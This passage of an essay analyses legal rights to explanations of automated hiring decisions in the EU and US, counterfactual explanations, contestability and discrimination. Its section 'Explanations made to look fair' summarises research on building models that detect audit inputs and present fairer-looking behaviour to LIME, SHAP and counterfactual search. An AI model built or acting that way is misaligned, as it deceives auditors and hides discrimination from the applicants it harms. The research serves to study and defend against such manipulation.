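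The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The firm has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The firm has to give an explanation even if the system is complex.

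In paragraph 62, the judges wrote that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. An employer could reasonably take it as encouragement, but the judges did not say that such a statement is always enough. They left that assessment to the Austrian court and were discussing the kind of credit profiling in that case.

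The letter about one more skill might not meet another requirement in the same judgment, that the explanation let people understand which of their data the firm used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should understand how the firm used those data. An applicant told only that one more skill would have been enough learns that skills counted, but not that experience and the certificate did too. For the points rule, the employer can easily fix this by listing all three sufficient changes, which together mention every feature. It could also print the whole rule, which is not a complex formula. With 200 features, it would need to combine a few counterfactuals with a short account of the main kinds of data that counted.

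The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" is harder to meet for employers that screen with language models. If the software writes a plausible reason that played no part in the score, the employer has not explained that procedure. An employer also fails to explain it by giving applicants counterfactuals that a model proposed without testing, since many of them would not change its decision. Repeated tests on edited CVs are slower, but they at least produce a true statement about how the system behaves.

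According to the judgment, the right to an explanation exists mainly to let people express their view on an automated decision and contest it effectively. The letter may not serve this purpose, because its advice about one more skill is meant to help with the next application. An applicant who thinks the employer made a mistake needs different information.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

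Dun & Bradstreet also argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold further explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had listed what the customer would need, including the data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Much of this information would have been commercially sensitive, and the list of scores would have contained data about other people.

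The CJEU did not accept a blanket refusal, but it did not order the firm to give her all this. A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets. Austrian law had excluded access, as a general rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because the interests must be weighed case by case.

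A counterfactual explanation avoids much of this conflict. "One more required skill would have been enough" doesn't reveal the weights or the cutoff, and it mentions nobody else. The employer would need only one fact about its own applicant from the vendor to send it. Other explanations are riskier. In the example round with eight applicants and five places, telling people that the lowest successful score was 19 reveals a colleague's score to anyone who knows who got the last place. A comparison with the successful candidate's seven years of experience and four skills reveals even more. At a company with 500 interviewees, the cutoff alone identifies nobody in practice.

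The counterfactual's brevity also makes it hard to check. Applicants who doubt the explanation can complain to the data protection authority, which can examine the full rule. This gives some protection against employers that cherry-pick counterfactuals, although few people will go to that trouble over one rejection.

### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from one of the "high-risk" systems listed in an annex to the Act. The list includes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

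Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a human takes part in the decision. A recruiter who relies on a score and then decides for themselves has still acted on the system's output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, so it could mostly serve applicants who fall outside Article 22.

It is unclear whether applicants can already use Article 86. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the main rules for listed high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, to 2 December 2027. The text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and the regulation does not change it. *EU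 AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), by the American law firm Steptoe, confirms that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates. Read literally, the law has therefore required employers to answer Article 86 requests since August.

Employers have two replies. The first is that the provision classifying systems as high-risk is in Section 1, so no recruitment software legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Applicants could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in the annex, which was not postponed. The second reply seems stronger. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes the organisations that use a system as well as those that sell it, so the exemption would cover employers using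 today's screening software unless its design changes significantly after that date.

An applicant rejected this month could cite Article 86, but probably shouldn't count on it. Cooley (2026), another law firm, leaves the article out of its list of duties that keep their original dates, though it does not present the list as complete. Employers that keep using older software may not have to answer requests for an explanation even after December 2027. According to the regulation's introductory text, the exemption covers a whole type and model of system, so it also applies to new customers of an old product. How long a system stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant design change. A vendor such as Talenteria, which releases a new version about once a month, might lose the exemption quickly or, if every change is small, keep it for years. Systems intended for public authorities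 have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

### The United States

American federal law gives rejected applicants no general right to a reason. Colorado came closest to creating one for decisions that involve AI. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required an employer that used a high-risk system in an adverse decision to state the principal reason or reasons for the decision, how and how much the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. Applicants could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, with a human reviewer where technically feasible.

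Colorado has repealed that act. Its replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 and seems to require less explanation of why an applicant was rejected. The old act required employers to give the principal reasons for a decision, while the new one requires them to describe the decision and the software's role in it. A rejected applicant in Denver might therefore learn that software scored the application and that the score led to the rejection, but not that skills were a factor. The two acts are closer on data, correction and human review, though the new one leaves more for the applicant to request.

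The loss to applicants is limited. Under the old act, as with American credit notices, the principal reason could have been as short as "length of experience". An applicant would have learned something about why they failed, but not how much more experience they needed.

California's privacy regulations give people a right to access information about automated decisions, including hiring decisions, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. An applicant can ask for the technology's purpose, enough about its logic to understand how it turned their data into an output, the result, and how the business used that result. The regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A recruiter counts as involved in the decision if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change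 the decision. This test is more concrete than anything in the text of the GDPR.

Two exceptions narrow the Californian rules. Businesses must normally let people opt out of automated decisions, but an employer can refuse if it uses the technology only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Applicants keep their right to information in that case, but the second exception lets businesses withhold trade secrets. The business first decides for itself how much secrecy is justified, and the applicant has to persuade a regulator that it was wrong, whereas in the EU an authority or court decides.

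In January 2026, two job seekers filed a lawsuit in California against Eightfold, which sells software that scores candidates for employers. They claimed that its scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which mostly concerns credit files and background checks. An employer that uses such a report must give the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights before rejecting them, and the applicant can dispute mistakes. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it works with data that candidates share or its customers provide.

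If the claim succeeds, applicants could see what a vendor holds on them in time to correct it, which none of the other laws guarantees. They still might not get an explanation, because the 1970 act entitles people to the information in their file but not to an account of the reasoning, and it lets agencies withhold risk scores and similar predictions when someone asks for their file. The claim would also not help applicants to an employer that built its own software, since the act's duties apply only when another company supplies the report.

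### The letter under each law

Suppose the employer answers every request with "One more required skill would have been enough." The table shows how that answer would fare.

| Law | When it applies | What the employer has to explain | Is the sentence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, software decides | Now, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied, including which data counted | Perhaps, but it leaves out experience and the certificate |
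| GDPR, recruiter decides | Now, on request | Probably not the logic, but the applicant can get their data and score | The employer need not send it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Doubtful before 2 December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, it omits the system's role |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Repealed | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | No, it covers a reason at most |
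| Colorado, SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | The decision and the software's part in it | No, it omits the software's part |
| California | From 1 January 2027, on request | Purpose, logic, result and use of the result | Only in part |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | If courts accept that scores are consumer reports | The report itself, before the rejection | No, it arrives too late |

The sentence is not enough by itself under any of these laws, except possibly the GDPR. None of them prevents the employer from sending it, but a slightly longer letter would do much better: "Our software scored your application on years of experience, required skills and the professional certificate. It recorded four years, two skills and no certificate. Because the score was below the pass mark, we rejected the application without a recruiter reading it. You would have passed with one more required skill,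 the certificate, or two more years of experience. You can ask for a person to review the decision."

This letter describes the software's role, the data, the main elements of the decision and the changes that would have altered it, without disclosing anyone else's application. It would probably satisfy the CJEU's test and much of the Californian one. An employer might dislike admitting that no recruiter read the application, but a European employer has to be honest about that anyway if an applicant asks.

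### Contesting a decision

The longer letter helps applicants contest a rejection mainly because it shows what the software recorded. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain why the counterfactual alone helps so little. They define contestability as providing information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they count a review, a correction or a rerun as forms of revocation. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not prove the employer wrong.

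An applicant who wants recourse accepts the rejection and asks how to do better, so their interests roughly match the employer's. An applicant who contests a rejection suspects a mistake or an injustice, which the employer may prefer that they not find. An employer that chooses which true counterfactual to send can therefore do more harm to an applicant who is contesting the rejection, because a bad choice can hide the only fact that mattered, whereas it wastes only some of the time of an applicant who wants recourse.

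The two purposes also need counterfactuals about different features. Advice should mention things the applicant can change, while grounds for complaint often lie in things they can't change or that the employer should not have counted, such as a protected attribute. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected after a personality test. The useful counterfactual for him was that a better test result would have got him an interview. An employer might instead have told him, truthfully but uselessly, that more work experience would have been enough. Even the useful counterfactual would not have made his case alone, since he also had to show that his illness caused the result and did not affect his work.

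The employer also cannot simply report every suspicious counterfactual, because it would have to check combinations of features as well as single ones. A rejected applicant might pass if they were a white man, but still fail if only their race or only their sex were different. For n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible changes to check, which is three for two features, 63 for six and 1,023 for ten.

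A model that is accurate overall can still be wrong about one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's software predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often lack iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. "If you were not vegan, the prediction would be different" gives him grounds to object, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why. A job applicant might similarly know that the "gap" in their employment was a year at a firm with an unusual name. A counterfactual about gaps would let them object, but one about certificates would not reveal the mistake.

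The most obvious reason to contest a rejection is an error in the data, and counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find one. Suppose the applicant with 16 points actually holds the certificate and the software missed it. Their true score is 21, so they should have passed. They would notice the mistake at once if told that the certificate would have been enough, but not if told the same about one more skill or two more years. If the employer picks one of the three answers at random, the applicant has a one-in-three chance of discovering the mistake. Huang and Grote recommend showing people the data and asking whether it is right. Applicants in the EU can already demand to see their data under the general right of access. An employer could show all applicants their records before scoring anybody, and would then have fewer decisions to reverse.

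Contesting a decision also helps job applicants less than it helps bank customers. A customer gets the loan if the bank reverses its refusal, but if an employer admits three months later that it should have interviewed someone, the job has usually been filled. The employer could offer an interview for the next similar post, but neither the GDPR's right to contest nor Huang and Grote's argument specifies what the applicant should get.

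### Letting applicants ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose letting rejected people choose the questions, so that counterfactuals can help them contest decisions. An applicant could submit a limited number of altered applications, and the software would return the decision for each. Employers would find it harder to cherry-pick counterfactuals because they would no longer choose them. Applicants could also draw on what only they know. Someone who suspects that a career break counted against them could test a CV without it, and would not need to explain to the employer why they took it.

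Most people would not know what to ask. Behm knew about his illness but might not have connected it with a personality test. An applicant with five questions has to decide whether to start with the most likely explanation or spread the questions over very different features. Huang and Grote suggest giving applicants a summary of the features that matter most on average, and help from case workers who know the law, the statistics and earlier complaints. They accept that this is expensive, and they warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap solution that works without this support. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not report a trial.

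For a fixed scoring rule, answering the questions takes almost no computation. With a language model, five questions at 100 readings each take 500 readings, plus 100 for the CV as submitted. If a recruiter took part, the method covers only the software's part in the decision. Huang and Grote exclude such cases and admit that full automation is often unrealistic. In hiring, this leaves out many people who might want to complain.

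An employer could reduce the cost by tying the questions to the human review that applicants can already request. Applicants who request a review would first get their recorded data and a few questions. The reviewer could then focus on any error the answers exposed, and some applicants would probably drop the complaint if the answers exposed none.

### What repeated answers give away

Huang and Grote limit the number of questions because each answer, even a bare "pass" or "reject", also reveals something about the model. Suppose someone tests the points rule with two altered applications. The first, with three years, two skills and the certificate, scores 19 points and passes. The second, with three years, three skills and no certificate, scores 18 and fails. The person now knows that the certificate is worth more than a skill, although the employer has disclosed no weights. Further questions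 near the cutoff narrow them down.

Nobody could work out a complicated model's weights by hand, but a competitor could collect many questions and answers and train its own model to give the same results. Answers close to the cutoff are the most useful for this because they show where passing begins, and counterfactual explanations are close to the cutoff by design. A vendor that sells the same model to many employers has the most to lose, because the copy would work for all of them. Applicants could also use a good copy to test thousands of invented CVs in private and submit one that passes.

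The model's training data can also leak. An explanation based on a real applicant's record discloses that record directly. Data can also leak indirectly, because models often respond differently to cases they were trained on, for example with more confident scores. Someone who submits a colleague's details and gets an unusually confident score may be able to infer that the colleague's record was in the training data. If the model was trained on an employer's best current staff, this would reveal whom the employer rates highly. Such inferences are harder when the model returns only pass or reject instead of an exact score.

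A limit on questions per person does not limit the total. If the ICO's example company gave five questions to each of its 9,500 rejected applicants, they could ask 47,500 in all, and a website that collected the answers could reconstruct much of the rule. Huang and Grote point to methods that protect privacy by setting a budget for the whole system, which each answer partly uses up. Some of these methods also add random noise so that no single record has much influence on the output. Noise is a poor fit for this purpose because it does the most damage to answers near the cutoff. An applicant whose altered CV would pass by one point might be told that it fails, and drop a justified complaint.

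Employers whose rules are short and based on checkable facts can avoid the problem by publishing them, which leaves nothing to leak. For other employers, the safest arrangement is probably to let a case worker or the data protection authority ask the questions and pass on only the answers that bear on the complaint. The applicant loses some independence, but the case worker or authority can ask far more questions per case than an employer would risk allowing the public to ask.

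## Discrimination and unequal burdens

The seventh premise also requires that the employer can explain a rejection without being unfair to anyone. There are true explanations that no employer would want to send. Suppose the applicant with 16 points is a woman, and the software adds three points for anyone recorded as male. Changing her recorded sex would give her 19 points, so the employer could truthfully write, "If you had been a man, you would have been interviewed."

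### What the answer proves

When hiring software applies a fixed rule, anyone who has it can check whether an applicant's sex affected the result by changing that entry and running the software again. If the result changes, the software has treated two otherwise identical applications differently because of sex, a protected attribute that the law forbids employers to base hiring decisions on. American law uses nearly the same test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about dismissals, the US Supreme Court asked whether the employer would have chosen differently if the employee's sex had been different. If so, the employer has broken the law, even if other factors also contributed. An employer therefore can't defend itself by showing that the applicant would also have been selected with one more skill.

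If changing the entry makes no difference, that proves much less, because software that never receives an applicant's sex will always pass this test. Workday, an American company whose recruitment software many large employers use, told HR Dive (2026) that its AI tools are not trained to use, or even identify, protected characteristics. Such a tool could still disadvantage women through proxies, which are other features that correlate with a protected characteristic. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental CV-scoring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a club.

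Even the original points rule, which has no entry for sex, contains a possible proxy. Suppose the applicant entered the field six years ago and spent two of those years at home with a child:

| What changes | Years of experience | Required skills | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 16 | Rejected |
| Only the sex on the form | 4 | 2 | 16 | Rejected |
| Sex, and with it the childcare break | 6 | 2 | 20 | Interview |

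The third row is closer to what Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 under the name counterfactual fairness. A decision rule is fair to a person in this sense if

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | x, a)

Here A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual group, and a′ is another group. Ŷ is the rule's decision, y is any possible result, and x is the rest of the person's data. A causal model predicts which features would have been different if the person had belonged to the other group, with their other circumstances unchanged. If the model predicts that this applicant would not have taken the break as a man, the points rule is unfair to this applicant, even though changing the form made no difference.

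A rule that awards points for experience may disadvantage one group without being unlawful, since experience may be a good reason to prefer someone. The law usually assesses such criteria by comparing their effects on different groups. In the EU, a neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. Under the similar American theory of disparate impact, the employer has to show that the criterion is related to the job and necessary for the business. Courts often accept experience as a justification. In *Cadman* (2006), a case about pay, the CJEU held that employers normally need no special justification for rewarding length of service unless the worker raises serious doubts about that criterion.

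### Whether the question makes sense

The second and third rows give different answers to what sounds like the same question. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) think there is a more basic problem than which answer to choose. They imagine a woman called Nora and ask whether she would have been admitted to a university if she had not been Latina. To answer, someone has to say what race is and what about Nora would stay the same if hers were different.

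Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views of race. Sceptics hold that there are no races, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that race is a position in society, shaped by ancestry, appearance and who has power over whom. On this view, nobody can change an applicant's race and leave the rest of their life as it was. Only the third view, that race is a biological trait like eye colour, allows race to be changed by itself, and they reject it as scientifically outdated. They say that similar arguments apply to gender.

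Their other objection concerns which alternative to compare with the real case. Philosophers usually judge a counterfactual by the possible situations most similar to the actual one, but similarity is vague. The applicant's nearest male counterpart might have four or six years of experience, and he gets the interview in only one of these cases. A causal model replaces this problem with another, because someone has to decide which features depend on sex.

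Kusner and colleagues tried to avoid the first objection by changing only how others perceive a person's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people do not agree on what that perception is either. This reply seems weaker in hiring, where a researcher can send the same CV under two names, as Kline and others did with 83,000 invented applications, and see whether employers respond differently. The result is informative whatever race is, because it describes how employers treat a document, not how the applicant's life might have gone otherwise.

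So the employer would do better to write, "If our system had recorded you as male, with everything else the same, you would have passed." This wording avoids most of the objection, but it leaves out the career break. Kasirzadeh and Smart would allow counterfactuals about race and sex, but they ask anyone who uses them to state what they take the category to be, whom they consulted about it, what they held fixed and why.

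### How useful advice hides discrimination

Suppose the employer whose software adds three points for men follows the recommendations for good advice. It searches only for changes the applicant can make, so it excludes sex, age and her past childcare break. The search finds that one more required skill would have got her through, and the employer tells her so. This explanation is true and she can act on it. But she may then spend four months learning that skill to make up for a penalty the employer had no right to impose, and she has no reason to suspect it.

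Limiting the search to things applicants can change spares them useless advice, but it also removes the evidence of discrimination. The unrestricted search by Wachter and colleagues could recommend that a student become white, which the student can't do, but that result would be very useful to a lawyer trying to prove discrimination. The bank that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe hides its use of age in the same way when it tells a 65-year-old to reduce their debts.

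An employer can hide discrimination in a counterfactual explanation without meaning to, and one that does mean to can pick the most innocent-looking of several valid explanations. Sending every explanation that the applicant could act on doesn't solve the problem, because the letter would list a skill, a certificate and two more years of experience but leave out sex.

### Explanations made to look fair

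Researchers have also tested whether someone could build software that deceives an auditor. In earlier work, Slack, Hilgard and others fooled SHAP, the method for weighting features, and a similar method, LIME. Both methods study a model by running it on artificial variations of a case. They built a model that detected the artificial cases and applied a harmless rule to them, but used a protected attribute to score real people. Aïvodji and colleagues looked for simple rules that imitated an unfair model closely enough to pass as its explanation but made it look fairer.

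Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, examined the kind of search that Wachter and colleagues and DiCE use. It starts from the person's data and moves step by step towards a better result, so it may stop at a nearby answer or a distant one, depending on where it starts. The researchers trained a neural network together with a small fixed change to the data. When the search started from the real data, it found advice that was about equally hard to follow for both groups. When they first applied the change to the favoured group's data, the search found much easier advice for that group. In their credit example, the change for men was half a year of age.

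They tried this with four search methods on two datasets, one about credit and one about crime in American communities. In the crime data, the original method of Wachter and colleagues found changes averaging 35.7 in size for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would have seen almost no difference. With the hidden adjustment, the average for the other communities dropped to 1.8. Across all methods and datasets, the favoured group's advice became roughly 2 to 20 times easier to follow. The altered networks were about as accurate as the normal ones in most cases, though one lost over three percentage points.

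An employer that did this could tell men they need "one more skill" and tell women with the same application they need "one more skill and the certificate", and still pass an audit that used the standard method. The employer would have to know which method the auditor planned to use. The study tested only neural networks. When the search began at the average successful case, the advantage was about 17-fold. Starting from randomly altered data reduced it to 1.2-fold, but the network's accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. Using fewer features or smaller networks also weakened the trick. The trick would fail against the method of Ustun and colleagues, which checks every allowed combination of changes and so always finds the easiest one, wherever it starts. Under the points rule there are only 18 combinations to check.

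### A written reason as evidence

Few rejected applicants in the US have direct proof of discrimination, so courts let them build a case in steps. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the applicant first shows that they were qualified and that the employer rejected them in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The employer must then give a lawful reason. The applicant can win by showing that this reason is a pretext for discrimination. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination partly from the employer's false explanation.

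Courts also treat an explanation that changes over time as a possible sign of pretext, but several counterfactual explanations can be true at once. Suppose the employer writes that the certificate would have been enough, and a year later a manager testifies that the applicant had too little experience. Under the points rule both statements are correct, but a jury could easily take the second for a new excuse. That suspicion would be deserved if recruiters had redefined their criteria to suit a favourite candidate, but a language model that words its reasons differently each time would create the same appearance by accident. The letter that lists all three sufficient changes is safer, since the manager's testimony about experience would not contradict it.

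Letters can also help applicants who bring disparate impact claims. One letter provides little evidence of a rule's effect on women, but several thousand might show that the software favors applicants with unbroken careers. Still, a court can order the employer to produce its records, which contain the features, the scores and the cutoff. Withholding explanations therefore mainly makes it less likely that someone sues.

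### When silence counts against the employer

In the EU, an employer's silence about why it rejected an applicant can count as evidence of discrimination. Galina Meister, a systems engineer of Russian origin, applied in 2006 for a job as a software developer at a German company. The company rejected her without an interview, advertised the job again, and rejected her a second time, all without giving reasons. She suspected discrimination on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person who got the job.

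In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the CJEU held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the company had hired anyone. But it added that an employer's refusal to give any information can be one of the facts from which a court presumes discrimination, and the employer then has to prove that it did not discriminate. The national court must weigh the refusal together with the other circumstances. The CJEU mentioned that the company did not dispute the applicant's expertise and had twice failed to invite her to an interview.

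Galina Meister lost her case in 2013, when Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that the employer's refusal to give her information about the hiring, together with the other circumstances, was not enough to presume discrimination. An employer that says nothing therefore takes a modest legal risk, which is greater if the applicant was plainly qualified. German law limits compensation to three months' pay for someone who would not have got the job anyway. Such an applicant can still win money for an unfair screening without proving that the interview would have gone well.

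The counterfactual letter would count as information, so it would probably remove this risk. But if the letter left out a counterfactual that pointed to discrimination and gave only one that did not, it could harm the employer more than silence would, should the applicant later obtain the scoring rule.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

In a major American case about screening software, the applicants mostly received no explanation. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its software. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Mobley's CV names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. They also allege that Workday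 trains its AI on employers' existing staff and so may reproduce old biases, which the company disputes.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally, but let the disparate impact claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case. The guidance the agency cited has since been removed. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, but applicants can still bring disparate impact claims in private lawsuits.

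Workday has lost most of the procedural disputes since then. In March 2026 the judge held that the federal law on age discrimination lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims. She also dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim for lack of detail. HR Dive reported that the plaintiffs responded with a list of suspected proxies, including employment gaps and medical leave, which often accompany illnesses such as cancer. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge let the claims under California law proceed in June and refused Workday an early appeal in July.

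The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of all affected applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

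Workday's main argument in November depends on how little applicants know about the way they were assessed. To belong to the age group, a person must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI features. Workday says there is no evidence that this happened to the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It says that customers decide whether to turn the features on, and that 112 of the employers mentioned in the plaintiffs' statements had done so and nearly 500 had not. A notice that the software had scored an application would have settled this point for anyone who received one.

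Workday also argues that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. That is weak evidence in either direction because most applications fail everywhere, and Mobley's own record is weak evidence for the same reason. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone with average chances would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of failing 100 times in a row. But if all 100 jobs were as competitive as those at the ICO's example company, more than a third of equally qualified people would fail every time. So applicants can't tell from their rejections alone whether a rule is biased.

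### The advice to say nothing

The usual legal advice therefore suits some employers better than others. When a recruiter rejects someone on an impression, nobody can check the reason, and the recruiter may later give a different one. An American employer in this position has little to gain from putting anything in writing, although the applicant would benefit from knowing the reason.

Explaining rejections carries less legal risk when the employer uses a fixed rule that it has already checked for bias. The employer can produce the same kind of letter for everyone, and the letters will match its records if someone sues. Each letter also records the employer's reasons before there is a dispute, so it is harder to accuse the employer of inventing them later. In the EU, an employer that lets software decide must explain the decision on request anyway, and refusing to give any information could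 contribute to a presumption of discrimination under *Meister*.

If the rule gives men extra points, an employer can't defend itself by staying silent or by sending a letter. An employer that stays silent keeps breaking the law with every round of applications, and the number of possible claims grows. Sending selective letters has the same effect and also creates a written record of misleading reasons. The employer needs to correct the rule before it writes to anyone.

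### Equal rejection, unequal cost

Even a rule that rejects two groups at equal rates can leave one of them with a harder way back. Take a second applicant who, like the first, has four years of experience, two skills, no certificate and 16 points. The second applicant looks after small children and has a third of the first one's free time, so studying takes three times as long. They also have less money. Suppose that spending a pound is as hard for them as spending £1.50 is for the first applicant. As before, each month of waiting costs the equivalent of £100:

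| Change | Cost to the first applicant | Cost to the second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| One more skill | £700 | £1,650 |
| Certificate | £1,100 | £1,950 |
| Two more years of experience | £2,400 | £2,400 |

Two rejected applicants receive the same letter, but following its advice costs the second applicant more than twice as much. The second applicant also needs a year to learn the skill named in the letter, so they may miss the next round of applications.

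If a larger share of women than men have the second applicant's higher costs, women would pay more on average to make the change. Suppose that all rejected applicants have this same application, and that 30% of the women and 10% of the men have the higher costs. The cheapest change then costs women £985 on average and men £795, although the software treats them identically.

### Measuring the difference

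This comparison of averages is the most common measure of fairness in recourse. For a group g, it is

average cost(g) = (sum of the cheapest successful change for each rejected member of g) / (number of rejected members of g)

Slack and colleagues call a model recourse fair if the averages of two groups differ by no more than a chosen amount. Everything depends on how someone measures the cost. Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, use the distance to the cutoff. For a rule that adds up weighted features, that is

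distance = (cutoff − score) / √(sum of the squared weights)

Under the points rule, both applicants are 3 / √(4 + 16 + 25), or about 0.45, from the cutoff. A measure based only on distance would treat their burdens as equal.

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measure effort by weighting each feature by how hard it is to change. They used records of 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. Men and women repaid almost equally often (93.2% and 93.1%) and had nearly the same credit scores. They trained models that met the usual standards of fairness, such as approving both sexes at the same rate. Even so, the women these models rejected were further from approval than the rejected men.

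The gap is uncertain. Fang and colleagues compared the two groups' distances with a statistic that is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The statistic averaged 0.125 for the model that approved both sexes at the same rate, with a standard deviation of 0.093 across five runs. All the borrowers in the data had received their loans, so the "rejected" ones are those the model would have refused.

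Their measure would also miss the difference between the two job applicants. It gives everyone the same weights, so for their type of model, ignoring limits on what people can change, effort is the score shortfall divided by a constant. Their result therefore means that rejected women had lower scores than rejected men, not that women found it harder to raise their scores. To measure that difficulty, an employer would need to know about applicants' time, money and family duties, which many applicants would rather not reveal.

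*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) also counts the side effects of an action. Suppose a man and a woman each have 16 points and cannot study outside work. Their manager gives technical projects to men, so the man learns one of the required skills during his next year and reaches 22 points. The woman gains only the two points for the extra year and has to work another year to pass. She needs twice as long, although they started at the same distance from the cutoff and the same rule applies to both.

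Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose two tests. The first compares the average effort that causal recourse requires of each group. The second checks whether a particular woman would have needed the same effort had she been a man, with her background unchanged, so it is open to Kasirzadeh and Smart's objection. The first test avoids most of that objection because it compares real women with real men, but it still needs a causal model of what happens at work, which an employer that rejected these applicants is unlikely to have.

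### Auditing protected attributes separately

Letters with useful advice for rejected applicants cover only things they can do, so they leave out sex and race. An employer could test for discrimination separately by changing protected attributes and suspected proxies in applicants' files, then comparing the groups' results and how much applicants in each group would have to change to be accepted.

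The audit needs demographic data that employers often lack. Most applicants in the pymetrics study had not stated their race, although Bommasani and colleagues could still find positions that disadvantaged Black applicants. In the Workday case, the data the company handed over do not include age, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Employers could ask for demographic data and store them apart from the applications, but some applicants will not believe that recruiters never see them.

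Rejected applicants may also never learn the results of bias tests. In June 2026 the judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it. Companies have a reason to keep such tests secret, since a plaintiff could use a bad result against them. An outside auditor with access to the software and a duty to publish the results would help, as long as the employer does not know the exact method in advance.

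### Changing the rule

If the audit finds a problem, the employer could change the rule for everyone and stop asking applicants to make up for the problem themselves. For example, it could count no more than four years of experience. The woman who took the childcare break would still have 16 points, but her male counterpart with six years would drop to 16, so the break would no longer put her behind him.

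Fang and colleagues try something similar during training, penalising a model for any difference in average effort between men and women. This cut the gap by more than half and left the model about as accurate. When they also accounted for causal side effects, the gap fell by over 90%, but predictions got worse and expected losses on the loans rose.

Reducing the gap between two groups' average shortfalls can hurt the group it should help. Suppose two rejected women are 3 and 5 points short of passing, an average of 4, and the rejected men average 3. If a new rule also rejects a woman who used to pass, leaving her 1 point short, the women's average falls to 3 and matches the men's, but only because one more woman has been rejected. Fang and colleagues think something like this happened in their results, where the model seems to have become stricter with borrowers near the cutoff.

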